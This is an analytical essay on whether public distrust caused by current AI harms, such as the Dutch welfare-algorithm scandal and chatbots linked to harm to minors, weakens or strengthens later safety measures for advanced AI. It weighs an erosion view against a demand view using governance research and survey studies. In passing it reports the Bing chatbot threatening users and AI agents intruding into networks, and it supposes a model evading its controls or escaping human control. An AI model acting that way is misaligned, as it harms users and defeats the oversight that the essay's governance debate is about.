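# Does distrust caused by current AI harms make it harder to put safety measures for advanced AI in place?

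## What the question is and what it depends on

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and other bodies can control the development and use of artificial intelligence. One question in the field is whether distrust caused by current AI harms makes it harder to put safety measures for advanced AI in place. Current AI harms are those caused by systems already in use, including wrongful decisions about welfare payments, sexualised deepfakes, chatbots that hurt the minors who talk to them, and intrusions into computer networks by AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps). Advanced AI means systems that are markedly more capable than those in general use and could damage a whole society if they failed or were misused. Governments are still working out how to regulate such systems, while the public already has experience with current ones.

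One answer, the erosion view, is that distrust caused by current AI harms makes later safety measures harder to put in place. If that is right, an official who stops a faulty welfare algorithm also helps make later systems safer. If it is wrong, stopping the algorithm is still worth doing for the people it would have hurt, but it doesn't make later systems safer, and it competes with later safety work for staff and money.

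The erosion view borrows from the study of existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a condition an "existential risk factor" if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the response to one, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, proposed that some documented effects of existing AI are risk factors in this sense, even if nobody ever builds a machine of human-level intelligence. They offered this as a hypothesis and described plausible pathways, but did not measure them. The erosion view fits the part of Ord's definition about weakening the response, because a distrustful society may be slower to act or unable to.

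### The causal chain

The claim that current harms affect later safety by way of distrust has four links:

1. An AI system in use does damage, and people hear of it.
2. They come to distrust someone, which is to say that they expect a particular party to fail or to act against their interests.
3. Their distrust changes political support, public cooperation or institutional capacity (the staff, money, legal powers, knowledge and accepted authority with which a public body does its work).
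4. A safety measure for advanced AI becomes harder, or easier, to adopt and enforce as a result.

Distrust caused by current AI harms makes later safety measures harder to put in place only if every step in a chain holds. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, relying on AI risk profiles. For that scandal to affect advanced AI, people must first have drawn a lesson about somebody from it. That lesson must then have changed votes, compliance or budgets. Finally, a safety measure, such as compulsory testing of a powerful new model, must depend on whatever changed. If any step fails, the scandal does not affect later safety, however grave it was for the families. Even if each step is moderately likely, all three together are less likely. If, purely for illustration, each step had an even chance of holding once the one before it had held,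 all three would hold one time in eight.

Even if current harms cause distrust and that distrust affects safety measures for advanced AI, it could make them easier to put in place. Angry voters may withdraw their support from a regulator, or they may demand that parliament give it more powers. Most of the disagreement in later sections is about whether distrust helps or hinders safety measures, rather than whether it affects them at all.

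Evidence seldom bears on more than one link at a time, and it is easy to blame the harms for distrust that has other causes. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that the public starts from a trust deficit towards AI because the popular imagination has long treated it as something to fear and a cautionary tale about human hubris. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) points to a significant loss of trust in institutions and governments since the beginning of the century. Some of the distrust in any survey would presumably exist even if no AI system had ever failed. To attribute distrust to the harms, a researcher needs a comparison, such as the same people before and after a scandal, or an experiment in which only some participants read about a failure.

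### Whom people distrust

After an AI failure, people may distrust at least five things: the system that failed, AI in general, the companies that build it, the government that bought the system or should have overseen it, and the experts who warn of worse harms to come. Researchers have begun to distinguish between these. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures Americans' trust in government, companies and AI systems separately, and examines how each relates to support for weaker and stronger regulation.

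When an AI system fails, people may come to distrust the technology or the people responsible for it. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* draws on older psychological work, in which trust in a person rests on belief in their ability, benevolence and integrity, while trust in a technology rests on qualities such as whether it works. Trust in AI involves both kinds. Someone misled by a chatbot may conclude that the software is poor, or that the firm knew it was poor and released it anyway. Someone who draws the second conclusion distrusts the people at the firm, and that distrust may extend to the next system because the same people will build it.

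People's opinion of AI in general can differ from their opinion of the tools they use. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 percent called it good for them personally. Opinion of the companies is worse. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which distrust extends well beyond the technology to the executives who promote it.

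Distrust of government may be more about competence than motive. *The Sanction of Authority* cites the US Congress's televised hearings on Facebook, where elected officials showed so little technical knowledge that, in the paper's judgment, the public could hardly trust them to write meaningful law in this area or punish companies that misbehave.

Trust in the experts who warn about AI is a separate question. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, though fewer than before the Covid-19 pandemic. That finding covers scientists of every kind, and people who warn about AI also face more specific suspicions. In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and AI executives, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear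 war. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that some critics saw the statement as an industry ploy to advertise its products or shape regulation, although most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Donald Trump has since called warnings about AI a "hoax".

It matters which of these parties people have in mind, because they can distrust one and still rely on another. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of US adults, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent supported making those companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Many respondents must have held both opinions, which are compatible because one reason to want independent standards is distrust of the companies. A single score for "trust in AI" would not show this combination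 of views.

Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it warranted when it stems from the system's actual inability to do what people count on it to do, and unwarranted otherwise. The paper's causal test for trust also applies to distrust. If changing how trustworthy the system is would not change people's attitude to it, the attitude depends on something other than the system. A related idea is calibrated trust, in which confidence matches the system's real capabilities and limits. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) treats both blind acceptance and blanket rejection as failures of calibration.

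These definitions come from research on users and machines, but they also apply to companies and public bodies. A voter who distrusts a firm because its product injured children has learned something true, and a law based on that lesson is probably a better law. Indiscriminate distrust spreads from the party that failed to others that did not, such as from a negligent chatbot company to the public laboratory that tests its models. This spread is called spillover, and the erosion view depends heavily on it, because the bodies that will have to guard against advanced AI are often not the ones that failed.

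*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites evidence that trust and distrust are related but separate dimensions, so low trust does not amount to high distrust. This complicates nearly every survey on the subject. For example, the 29 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents who had "not so much" trust in AI leaders may expect those leaders to do harm, or may have no reason yet to rely on them.

### Three kinds of safety measure

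Safety measures differ in what they ask of the public, and so in how much distrust can hurt them.

Rules on developers bind a few companies, and most citizens never have to do anything to comply. These rules include testing requirements, incident reports, licences and mandatory audits, in which independent auditors examine how a laboratory builds and checks its models. Brauner and Chan propose an audit regime with a standards body to set the requirements and domestic agencies to enforce them. Rules like these need votes in a legislature, and then an agency with enough skilled staff to read the auditors' reports. Distrust of the companies ought to help them, but distrust of government might not, because a government agency has to enforce them.

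Some safety measures need public cooperation, so they fail unless many people comply or a community consents. For example, a government might require identity checks for everyone who wants to use a very capable model, so that it can trace misuse. Or, in an emergency, it might ask millions of people to disconnect their machines while engineers contain an AI agent that is spreading from one machine to another. Even after parliament passes the identity law, it can fail if enough users borrow a login or move to an unregulated service. Distrust of the government, or of the experts who advise it, harms such measures after they are adopted, because it makes people less likely to cooperate.

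The remaining kind of measure needs delegated judgment, which means the public must let officials or experts decide using information it cannot see. Suppose a state laboratory tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory cannot publish the details without giving them to the people it is worried about, so the results stay classified and the public learns only whether the model may be sold. Citizens cannot check the decision, so those who believe the evaluators are incompetent or colluding with the company cannot see any evidence that would change their minds.

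A measure can fit more than one of these categories. For example, an audit whose findings stay secret is a rule on developers that also depends on delegated judgment, and it has the weaknesses of both. The categories lead us to expect that distrust does the least harm to rules on developers and the most harm to measures that need people to comply or to trust a judgment they can't check, but they don't prove that people behave this way.

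### Where the question arose

The question grew out of a disagreement between researchers who work on the present harms of AI and those who work on its long-term risks. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, reported that she often heard worries about superintelligence dismissed as a distraction from a real current problem, such as biased algorithms or data privacy. She found little competition for funding and talent, because most of the donors and researchers drawn to advanced AI would not otherwise have gone to the other field. She did find competition for media attention, and coverage of superintelligence had been so sensational that she would gladly have seen it stop.

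A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the division was a mistake. They wrote that people concerned with the long term should attend to the short term, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. The erosion view is a special case of this idea, in which today's distrust affects those outcomes.

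In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four separate matters of degree: how capable the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Confusing capability with effects led researchers to neglect the lasting consequences of systems already in use. The question about distrust concerns a possible consequence of this kind, the effect of today's systems on decisions that may be years away.

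The dispute between the AI ethics and AI safety camps intensified after the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. A commentary from CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, complained that "longtermists" would rather discuss hypothetical human extinction than regulate the AI used in hospitals, hiring and public administration. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes with the safety side, found in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from those who study present harms. He also pointed out that the complaint that extinction risk distracts from present harms assumes the total attention paid to AI is fixed. If talk of extinction makes people take AI more seriously, both camps can gain.

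The limited evidence suggests that reading about existential risk does not distract individuals from current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which such reading raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. The same review cautions that the experiment leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Even if talk about future risks does draw attention from present harms, that would not show whether present harms weaken or strengthen safety measures for advanced AI.

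Brauner and Chan, who had helped to collect signatures for the 2023 statement, reconciled the two concerns differently, arguing that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. One is that engineers do not know how to design systems that reliably behave as intended. For example, one health system meant to allocate care by need, but its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. Another is that competition and weak accountability push organisations to deploy systems without enough checks, as they say Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. If so, a remedy such as independent audits would address both problems.

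That argument differs from the erosion view because it doesn't depend on distrust. Current harms and the dangers of advanced AI can share a cause without one leading to the other. Brauner and Chan could be right about the audits even if no scandal had ever changed anyone's opinion of a regulator. The erosion view also claims that the harm itself does political damage. If so, it would matter to prevent even harms whose technical causes have nothing in common with the dangers of advanced AI.

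Lawfare, a publication on law and security, has published a legal argument that concern about present harms and concern about advanced AI are compatible, because many of the rules against present harms are also first steps towards regulating advanced systems. The people who focus on present harms and those who focus on long-term risks have moved somewhat closer since. AlgorithmWatch works mainly on present harms, but its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus.

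There are three views of how distrust affects later safety measures. The erosion view is that distrust uses up support, cooperation and capacity that governments will need later. The demand view is that distrust makes safety measures easier to pass because it creates the demand for them. The misdirection view is that distrust produces action, but against the wrong targets or by blunt means. Each view can be right about a different party or measure. For example, about two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll opposed building new data centres, and someone who holds the misdirection view would point out that a town can reject a data centre without anyone having tested a model.

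## The case that current harms weaken later safety measures

Governments can more easily close schools, ration electricity or order a company to switch off a model when most people think they are competent and honest. If AI systems already in use weaken that belief, the damage to later safety measures begins years before anyone builds an advanced system, and good technical research won't repair it.

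Ord's idea of an existential risk factor makes this claim precise enough to test, at least in principle. He took the idea from public health, where researchers measure how much ill health each disease causes, but also how much would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord similarly asks how much the total risk of existential catastrophe would fall if a given factor disappeared. He has put the total risk for this century at about one in six, and suggested that eliminating war between great powers might remove as much as a tenth of it, or between one and two percentage points. For distrust, the question is how much lower the risk would be if no institution had lost credibility because of current AI harms. None of the writers discussed below has estimated that difference.

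### From social media to weaker government

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen begin with the software that chooses what people see in search results and on social media. Companies tune it to hold attention, so it favours angry posts and tends to show people what they already agree with. The public becomes more polarised and less well informed, and so more susceptible to campaigns such as Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election. They argue that these effects erode trust in democratic structures and processes and leave them less able to respond to existential risks. Convincing fakes also let people dismiss true and damaging evidence as fake, a problem known as the liar's dividend.

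On this account, AI can cause distrust even when people don't know that an AI system did anything wrong. In the Dutch benefits scandal, people could learn that a public body had relied on a faulty system, and blame that body. A voter who believes a false story about rigged ballots distrusts election officials, and may never think about the algorithm that showed her the story. AI helped cause the distrust in both cases, but the remedies differ, because fixing welfare algorithms would not address false stories about elections.

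Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew their argument as a diagram. Arrows lead from current and near-term AI, by way of its effects on politics and information, to the main sources of existential risk. Some arrows lead instead to general risk factors, which raise the risk from any source, such as poor political decisions or the diversion of resources. The main paths are these:

- Tension between states can start an AI arms race, in which developers neglect safety and governments neglect other dangers. It can also lead to a war with nuclear or biological weapons.
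- Technology companies can gain more power to lobby governments, which distorts political decisions.
- States can use AI to watch their citizens, which makes a lasting repressive regime more likely.
- Social media can change how people behave collectively. That worsens political decisions, and it also worsens pandemics and climate change, where the outcome depends on what millions of people do.
- Malicious users can apply AI to designing pathogens or spreading disinformation.
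- Training large models emits carbon.

Distrust is one step in a causal chain that starts with social media. This chain affects advanced AI only indirectly, by weakening political decisions in general, whereas the arms race leads directly to unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of humanity). Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen were less concerned about relations between states and citizens than about relations among states, because they connected state-citizen relations only to repression. They called such comparisons highly uncertain.

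In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) describe how awareness of what AI can do could spread distrust. People who know that software can produce convincing falsehoods and tailor persuasion to individuals may find it harder to judge whether any source is trustworthy. Credible sources then lose trust too, and cooperation becomes harder. For example, they think hesitancy about vaccines and masks during Covid-19 probably came from too little trust in public health advice. Distrust could similarly hinder the response to an AI emergency if a safety agency published genuine evidence that a model was evading its controls and much of the public thought it was fabricated.

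AI might also have benefits. Clarke and Whittlestone mention earlier warning of disease outbreaks and ways for laboratories to prove that they are working safely. A literature review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), finds that AI can help large groups reach consensus but may also erode trust in institutions. These benefits don't refute the erosion view, which is about the harms, but they matter when estimating how much trust will be left.

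### Small harms that add up

Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an alternative called the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and make a society less resilient, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her account, the disruptions also make each other worse. For example, a government might expand AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further.

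Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. In it, deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Attempts to restore order falter because years of disinformation have left the public divided and distrustful. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

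Kasirzadeh uses the scenario to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without superintelligence, through harms that people usually treat as ethical or social problems. The scenario can't establish how likely that is, and Kasirzadeh leaves the timing open and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. It also can't isolate the effect of distrust, because so much else has gone wrong by 2040 that even a trusting public might not have recovered from the blackouts. Distrust does most of its damage after the disaster has begun, by hindering the response. This resembles a safety measure failing because the public won't cooperate, and it is little evidence about whether a parliament could have passed rules on developers ten years earlier.

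Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies around the world. Interconnection is a good reason to expect shocks to spread, but most economies recovered from Covid-19, so it gives little reason to expect permanent damage. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that recognising the interactions allows researchers to look for warning signs, though she accepts that the monitoring systems still need a lot of development.

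Gradual erosion would be hard to notice. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that harms from repeated use of AI get too little attention because there is no vivid event to point to. Such harms are also hard to measure, and hard to attribute to AI because users bring their own beliefs and troubles to a chatbot. The paper's case study covers harm to users through flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy, rather than distrust of government. The paper uses the history of social media to suggest mechanisms that researchers should test, and does not claim that AI will have the same effects.

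In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the extra use may not have been the cause. Similarly, if a researcher found that heavy users of social media trust their government less, social media might not be the cause. Good evidence is scarce because gradual harm is hard to measure, but that difficulty isn't evidence that trust is eroding.

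### Trust in government

In an essay for IPS Journal, Woods (2026), dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, writes that citizens who trust governing institutions are generally more willing to defer to experts and accept regulatory decisions. Most people can't evaluate safety claims about machine learning, just as they can't evaluate the design of a clinical trial, so they rely on their opinion of the institutions that develop and regulate the technology. If Woods is right, a regulator that has lost the public's trust will struggle even when its decisions are sound. By 2020, for example, only 27 percent of Americans believed genetically modified foods were safe, although about 88 percent of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought so.

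The essay supports the erosion view less than it might seem to. Woods mainly worries that distrust will slow AI adoption by making companies lose customers and permits for data centres. Slower adoption isn't a failed safety measure, and some people who worry about advanced AI would welcome it.

Woods also argues that low trust in government makes Americans wary of AI, whereas the erosion view depends on AI failures lowering trust in government. In her account, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency made matters worse when it dismantled a free system for filing taxes online. She cites surveys in which 39 percent of Americans trusted their government to do what is right, compared with at least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where there is more excitement about AI. That pattern is consistent with causation in either direction, or with some other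 difference between the countries explaining both.

### Other routes to the same result

Safety measures can also fail for reasons that have little to do with distrust. One way to identify them is to adapt Ord's question and ask whether the problem would remain if everyone trusted the government and its experts.

Polarisation could remain. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that when the public divides, elected representatives may refuse to compromise, and important laws then fail to pass. This could happen even if voters on each side trusted their own leaders completely. An arms race could also continue, because states and companies neglect safety out of fear that a rival will overtake them. A government might even find it easier to race if its citizens trusted it, since fewer of them would question the spending.

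Lobbying works on popular governments too. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The companies had influence because Australians used their services so much, regardless of what people thought of the government.

Clarke and Whittlestone also describe the pacing problem, in which new technology develops faster than governments can regulate it. Companies know more about their products than regulators do and can outbid them for skilled staff. A technology's effects are also difficult to predict until it is widely used, and by then they are hard to change. These limits on institutional capacity would exist even in a very trusting society, although distrust could make them worse if voters refused to pay for a larger agency.

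Current failures might weaken later safety measures without changing public opinion. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that governing autonomous weapons successfully would provide valuable practice and set a precedent for governing advanced AI. A government that fails to control today's systems misses that practice. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a similar point about surveillance, asking how democracies will handle more powerful technologies if even the most stable of them fail to meet their own standards now. Both arguments are good reasons to take current harms seriously, but neither is evidence that distrust weakens later safety measures.

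### The argument as a set of premises

None of these writers sets out the erosion view as a formal argument. Assembled from what they say, it has five premises:

1. Current AI harms make people more distrustful than they would otherwise be.
2. Their distrust extends to the institutions and experts that will have to guard against advanced AI.
3. It lasts, or builds up, until those institutions need to act.
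4. Safety measures for advanced AI depend on political support, public cooperation or institutional capacity, and the distrust reduces what they depend on.
5. The loss is greater than any help that distrust gives, for instance by creating demand for regulation.

If all five are true, current harms make later safety measures harder to put in place.

Much of the public's distrust is older than AI. This is the most direct objection to **premise 1**, and it is why testing the premise requires a comparison. Defenders of the premise can reply that AI only has to add to the distrust. If Kasirzadeh is right about thresholds, a small addition could matter a great deal in a society that is already fragile. But the smaller the addition, the more this reply depends on a threshold that nobody has located.

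**Premise 2** is about spillover, which researchers can test by telling people about one failure and then asking how much they trust a body that had no part in it. People may well judge the two separately. Someone who blames a chatbot company can turn to the government for protection, as many respondents to the Quinnipiac poll seem to have done. A defender of the erosion view can answer that in some of the worst scandals the government itself used the faulty system, so distrust would only have to spread from one part of government to another. Even so, citizens may not hold a laboratory that tests AI models responsible for what a tax office did.

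Another problem for **premise 3** is that people forget scandals, and institutions can apologise and reform. Surveys that follow the same people for years after a failure would show how long the distrust lasts. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models mathematically how public trust and controversy affect each other over time and states a condition for recovery, but only data can show whether a real public meets that condition. Defenders can reply that confidence has sometimes fallen for a long time without returning. Woods notes that the share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024. That decline had several causes, so it shows that distrust can last but not that one failure is enough to cause lasting distrust.

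**Premise 4** is more convincing for measures that need public cooperation or delegated judgment than for rules on developers. Its defenders rely heavily on examples from pandemics, where a vaccination campaign can fail because a third of the population refuses to take part. An audit of five AI companies doesn't need mass participation. Distrust can still weaken rules on developers, because a discredited agency will find it harder to keep the budget and legal powers it needs to enforce them, but this effect is indirect and probably smaller. Researchers could test this by comparing places with more and less trust, looking separately at whether each kind of measure passes and whether people comply with it.

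**Premise 5** has the least support. Woods herself writes that high levels of distrust tend to produce demands for stricter regulation, as happened with banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen chose not to assess AI's net effect on existential risk, so their diagram doesn't show whether the losses exceed the gains. Defenders of the erosion view can reply that anger may be enough to pass a law, but enforcing it takes years of steady funding and cooperation after the anger has faded. To test that reply, researchers would have to track regulators' powers, staff and budgets after earlier scandals. The argument fails without premise 5, even if the other four are true, because a society could lose a great deal of trust and still end up with stronger safety measures.

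## The case that distrust helps safety measures pass

Legislators have more problems than they can deal with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks AI as a concern below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that when voters care little about an issue, officials and interest groups settle it, and the AI industry has a powerful lobby. Majority support for regulation can therefore last for years without producing a law.

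According to the demand view, current AI harms can end this inaction. A harm gives people a reason to care about AI, and distrust of the company gives them a reason to want a law rather than wait for the company to fix its product. The economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors have modelled a similar link between distrust and demand for regulation in general. The strongest form of the demand view implies that a society would be in more danger if its AI systems did no obvious damage, because it would reach advanced AI with no rules or inspectors and no experience of using them.

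### How a sudden harm gets onto the agenda

Political scientists often explain the timing of new laws with a model that John Kingdon developed by interviewing people involved in American health and transport policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the three things that have to come together in this model: a problem that people think policymakers should address, a workable proposal, and a favourable political environment. Kingdon called them streams because each develops largely independently of the others, and he called the short period when someone can join them a policy window.

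A window can open because a statistic such as the crime rate gets worse, or because of a "focusing event" such as a plane crash. Kingdon used that term loosely, but the political scientist Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, reserves it for events that happen at a particular time and place. He calls an event potentially focusing if it is rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time.

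Some current AI harms fit the definition of a focusing event badly. A faulty welfare algorithm hurts people one at a time over several years, so the event, if there is one, is the day the scandal becomes public. A death that leads to a lawsuit against a chatbot company fits better.

A focusing event doesn't guarantee a new law, or any change at all. Birkland's cases suggest three conditions that make one more likely.

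An organised group has to keep the event in front of legislators. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and mentioned the spill by name. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and when they did, they spoke about oil spills in general.

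A proposal has to be ready in advance because the window for passing it closes quickly. Congress was able to pass the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it included many provisions that the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks didn't begin work until more than a year after them. If a similar window opened for AI, legislators would probably use whatever somebody had already drafted, which might be an audit regime or something much less useful.

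**A clear culprit** makes it harder to argue about what an event means. The Exxon Valdez spill had a named ship, a named company and pictures of oil-covered animals in a wilderness. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, so the industry could present it as proof that its safety systems worked. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security, among the few responses within its powers.

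Stix and Maas (2021) write in *Bridging the Gap* that AI policy has already shifted in this way in response to high-profile cases of algorithmic discrimination, surveillance and lack of transparency. They give three examples: the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in the UK's visa system; the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which regulates the use of AI in job interviews; and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. Legislators have since passed further laws after AI incidents, much as Congress tightened American drug law after disasters.

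These examples show that incidents can contribute to rules on AI, but they don't show how often. Stix and Maas make the observation in passing, in a paper about cooperation between researchers, and don't compare incidents that led to rules with incidents that didn't. Birkland acknowledges a related problem in his own theory, since nobody can tell how much attention an event has focused until its effects have played out. It is easy to find a disaster behind a law that has already passed, so a fair test would start with a list of AI incidents and count how many led to safety measures.

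### Pressure without a new law

Supporters of the demand view also expect public hostility to restrain AI companies even without new laws, because it can embolden critics, push companies into public commitments, and slow projects.

Public support makes it easier for people to use the power they have. At the start of the twentieth century, American journalists who exposed the big industrial trusts knew they would find readers because the public already resented the trusts. Their articles increased the resentment, which helped President Theodore Roosevelt act against the companies. Whistleblowers may also consider whether the public will support them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance, both had some reason to believe the public would care. An engineer who knows that her company hid a failed safety test is presumably more likely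 to speak out if she expects people to take her side.

Companies also try to appease a hostile public. BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" in the early 2000s, and ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks in 2018 after sustained pressure from investors. BP kept selling oil, and critics say such campaigns calm the public without changing the business. The reply is that BP would have kept selling oil anyway, and that a public commitment at least gives investors, campaigners and regulators something to hold a company to.

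Hostility can also slow or block policies and projects. Public opposition helped to defeat the repeal of Obamacare during Donald Trump's first term and to stop the extension of the Keystone XL oil pipeline. San Francisco and Boston have restricted facial recognition. Even a failed bill can give a company reason to spend more on safety and avoid a scandal, because another politician may try again after the next one.

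This last mechanism depends on public opinion being better at stopping things than at starting them. That helps people who want to delay AI development, but it helps less with creating a testing laboratory or an audit regime. A laboratory needs a founding law, a budget and skilled staff, and opponents can try to block each of these. The historical examples make the three mechanisms plausible, but they don't show how strong any of them would be for AI, and it would be just as easy to list unpopular industries that changed very little.

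### Which harms make people willing to act

Two recent studies tested which AI harms are most likely to move people from concern to action. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

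Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so that theme seemed to work regardless of the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last overall. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

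The high score for jobs needs some caution, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, so someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may take a course rather than write to a legislator. The study also measured only relative appeal, which means existential risk could rank last and still persuade some people, and even the top theme might not lead anyone to act.

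Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and published the results in March 2026. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention.

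The studies found that extinction motivates people least, but they differ on what motivates people most, partly because the American study had no messages about the environment. The studies also differed in which public they sampled and what they asked of participants, and opinion can change quickly. In the week the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked, more of the British participants wrote angrily about child safety. This weakly suggests that a current harm can change what people want done, although the trial wasn't designed to test that.

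Search data also support this view. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The rise shows that people were paying attention to regulation, though not necessarily that they supported it.

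Some of the people behind this research have an interest in the answer. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, and Social Change Lab set out to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use. This gives them a reason to think that mobilising the public is worthwhile. It doesn't obviously bias them towards one harm over another, because they mostly want to find a message that works.

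Willingness to act does not guarantee legislation. Social Change Lab acknowledged in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise people outside it. Even successful mobilisation may not change the law. A study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on what the government did. In Britain, nearly nine in ten people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, but the government's AI bill has stalled.

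A supporter of the demand view can answer that most policy questions never become prominent, and that lobbying works best when few voters are paying attention. If so, a scandal would change the situation that the finding describes. This reply is reasonable, but neither message study can confirm it, because neither followed a legislature or measured whether participants distrusted AI companies more after reading about a harm.

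### Does the anger carry over to advanced AI?

Someone who is furious about how chatbots affect children may have no opinion about whether a future model could escape human control. The demand view is right about advanced AI only if her concern spreads to that danger, or if a law passed because of anger like hers covers it.

Some campaigners expect concern about current AI harms to spread to advanced AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports the argument that worrying about jobs, surveillance and children can lead people to worry about losing control of AI, because in both cases a few unaccountable companies impose risks on everyone else. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people who talk about the problems they face now may also believe in the more extreme danger.

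People worried about current AI harms can campaign alongside people worried about advanced AI, as a march in London in February 2026 showed. PauseAI UK, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, organised it with Pull the Plug, a group focused on existing harms, and says the two were represented in equal numbers. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition asked for citizens' assemblies on AI, stronger safeguards on advanced AI and a global pause on frontier research. People who came because of current harms were therefore marching for measures on advanced AI. But only about 300 people marched, all committed enough to turn up, so the march is weak evidence of what an ordinary parent who is angry with a chatbot company would support.

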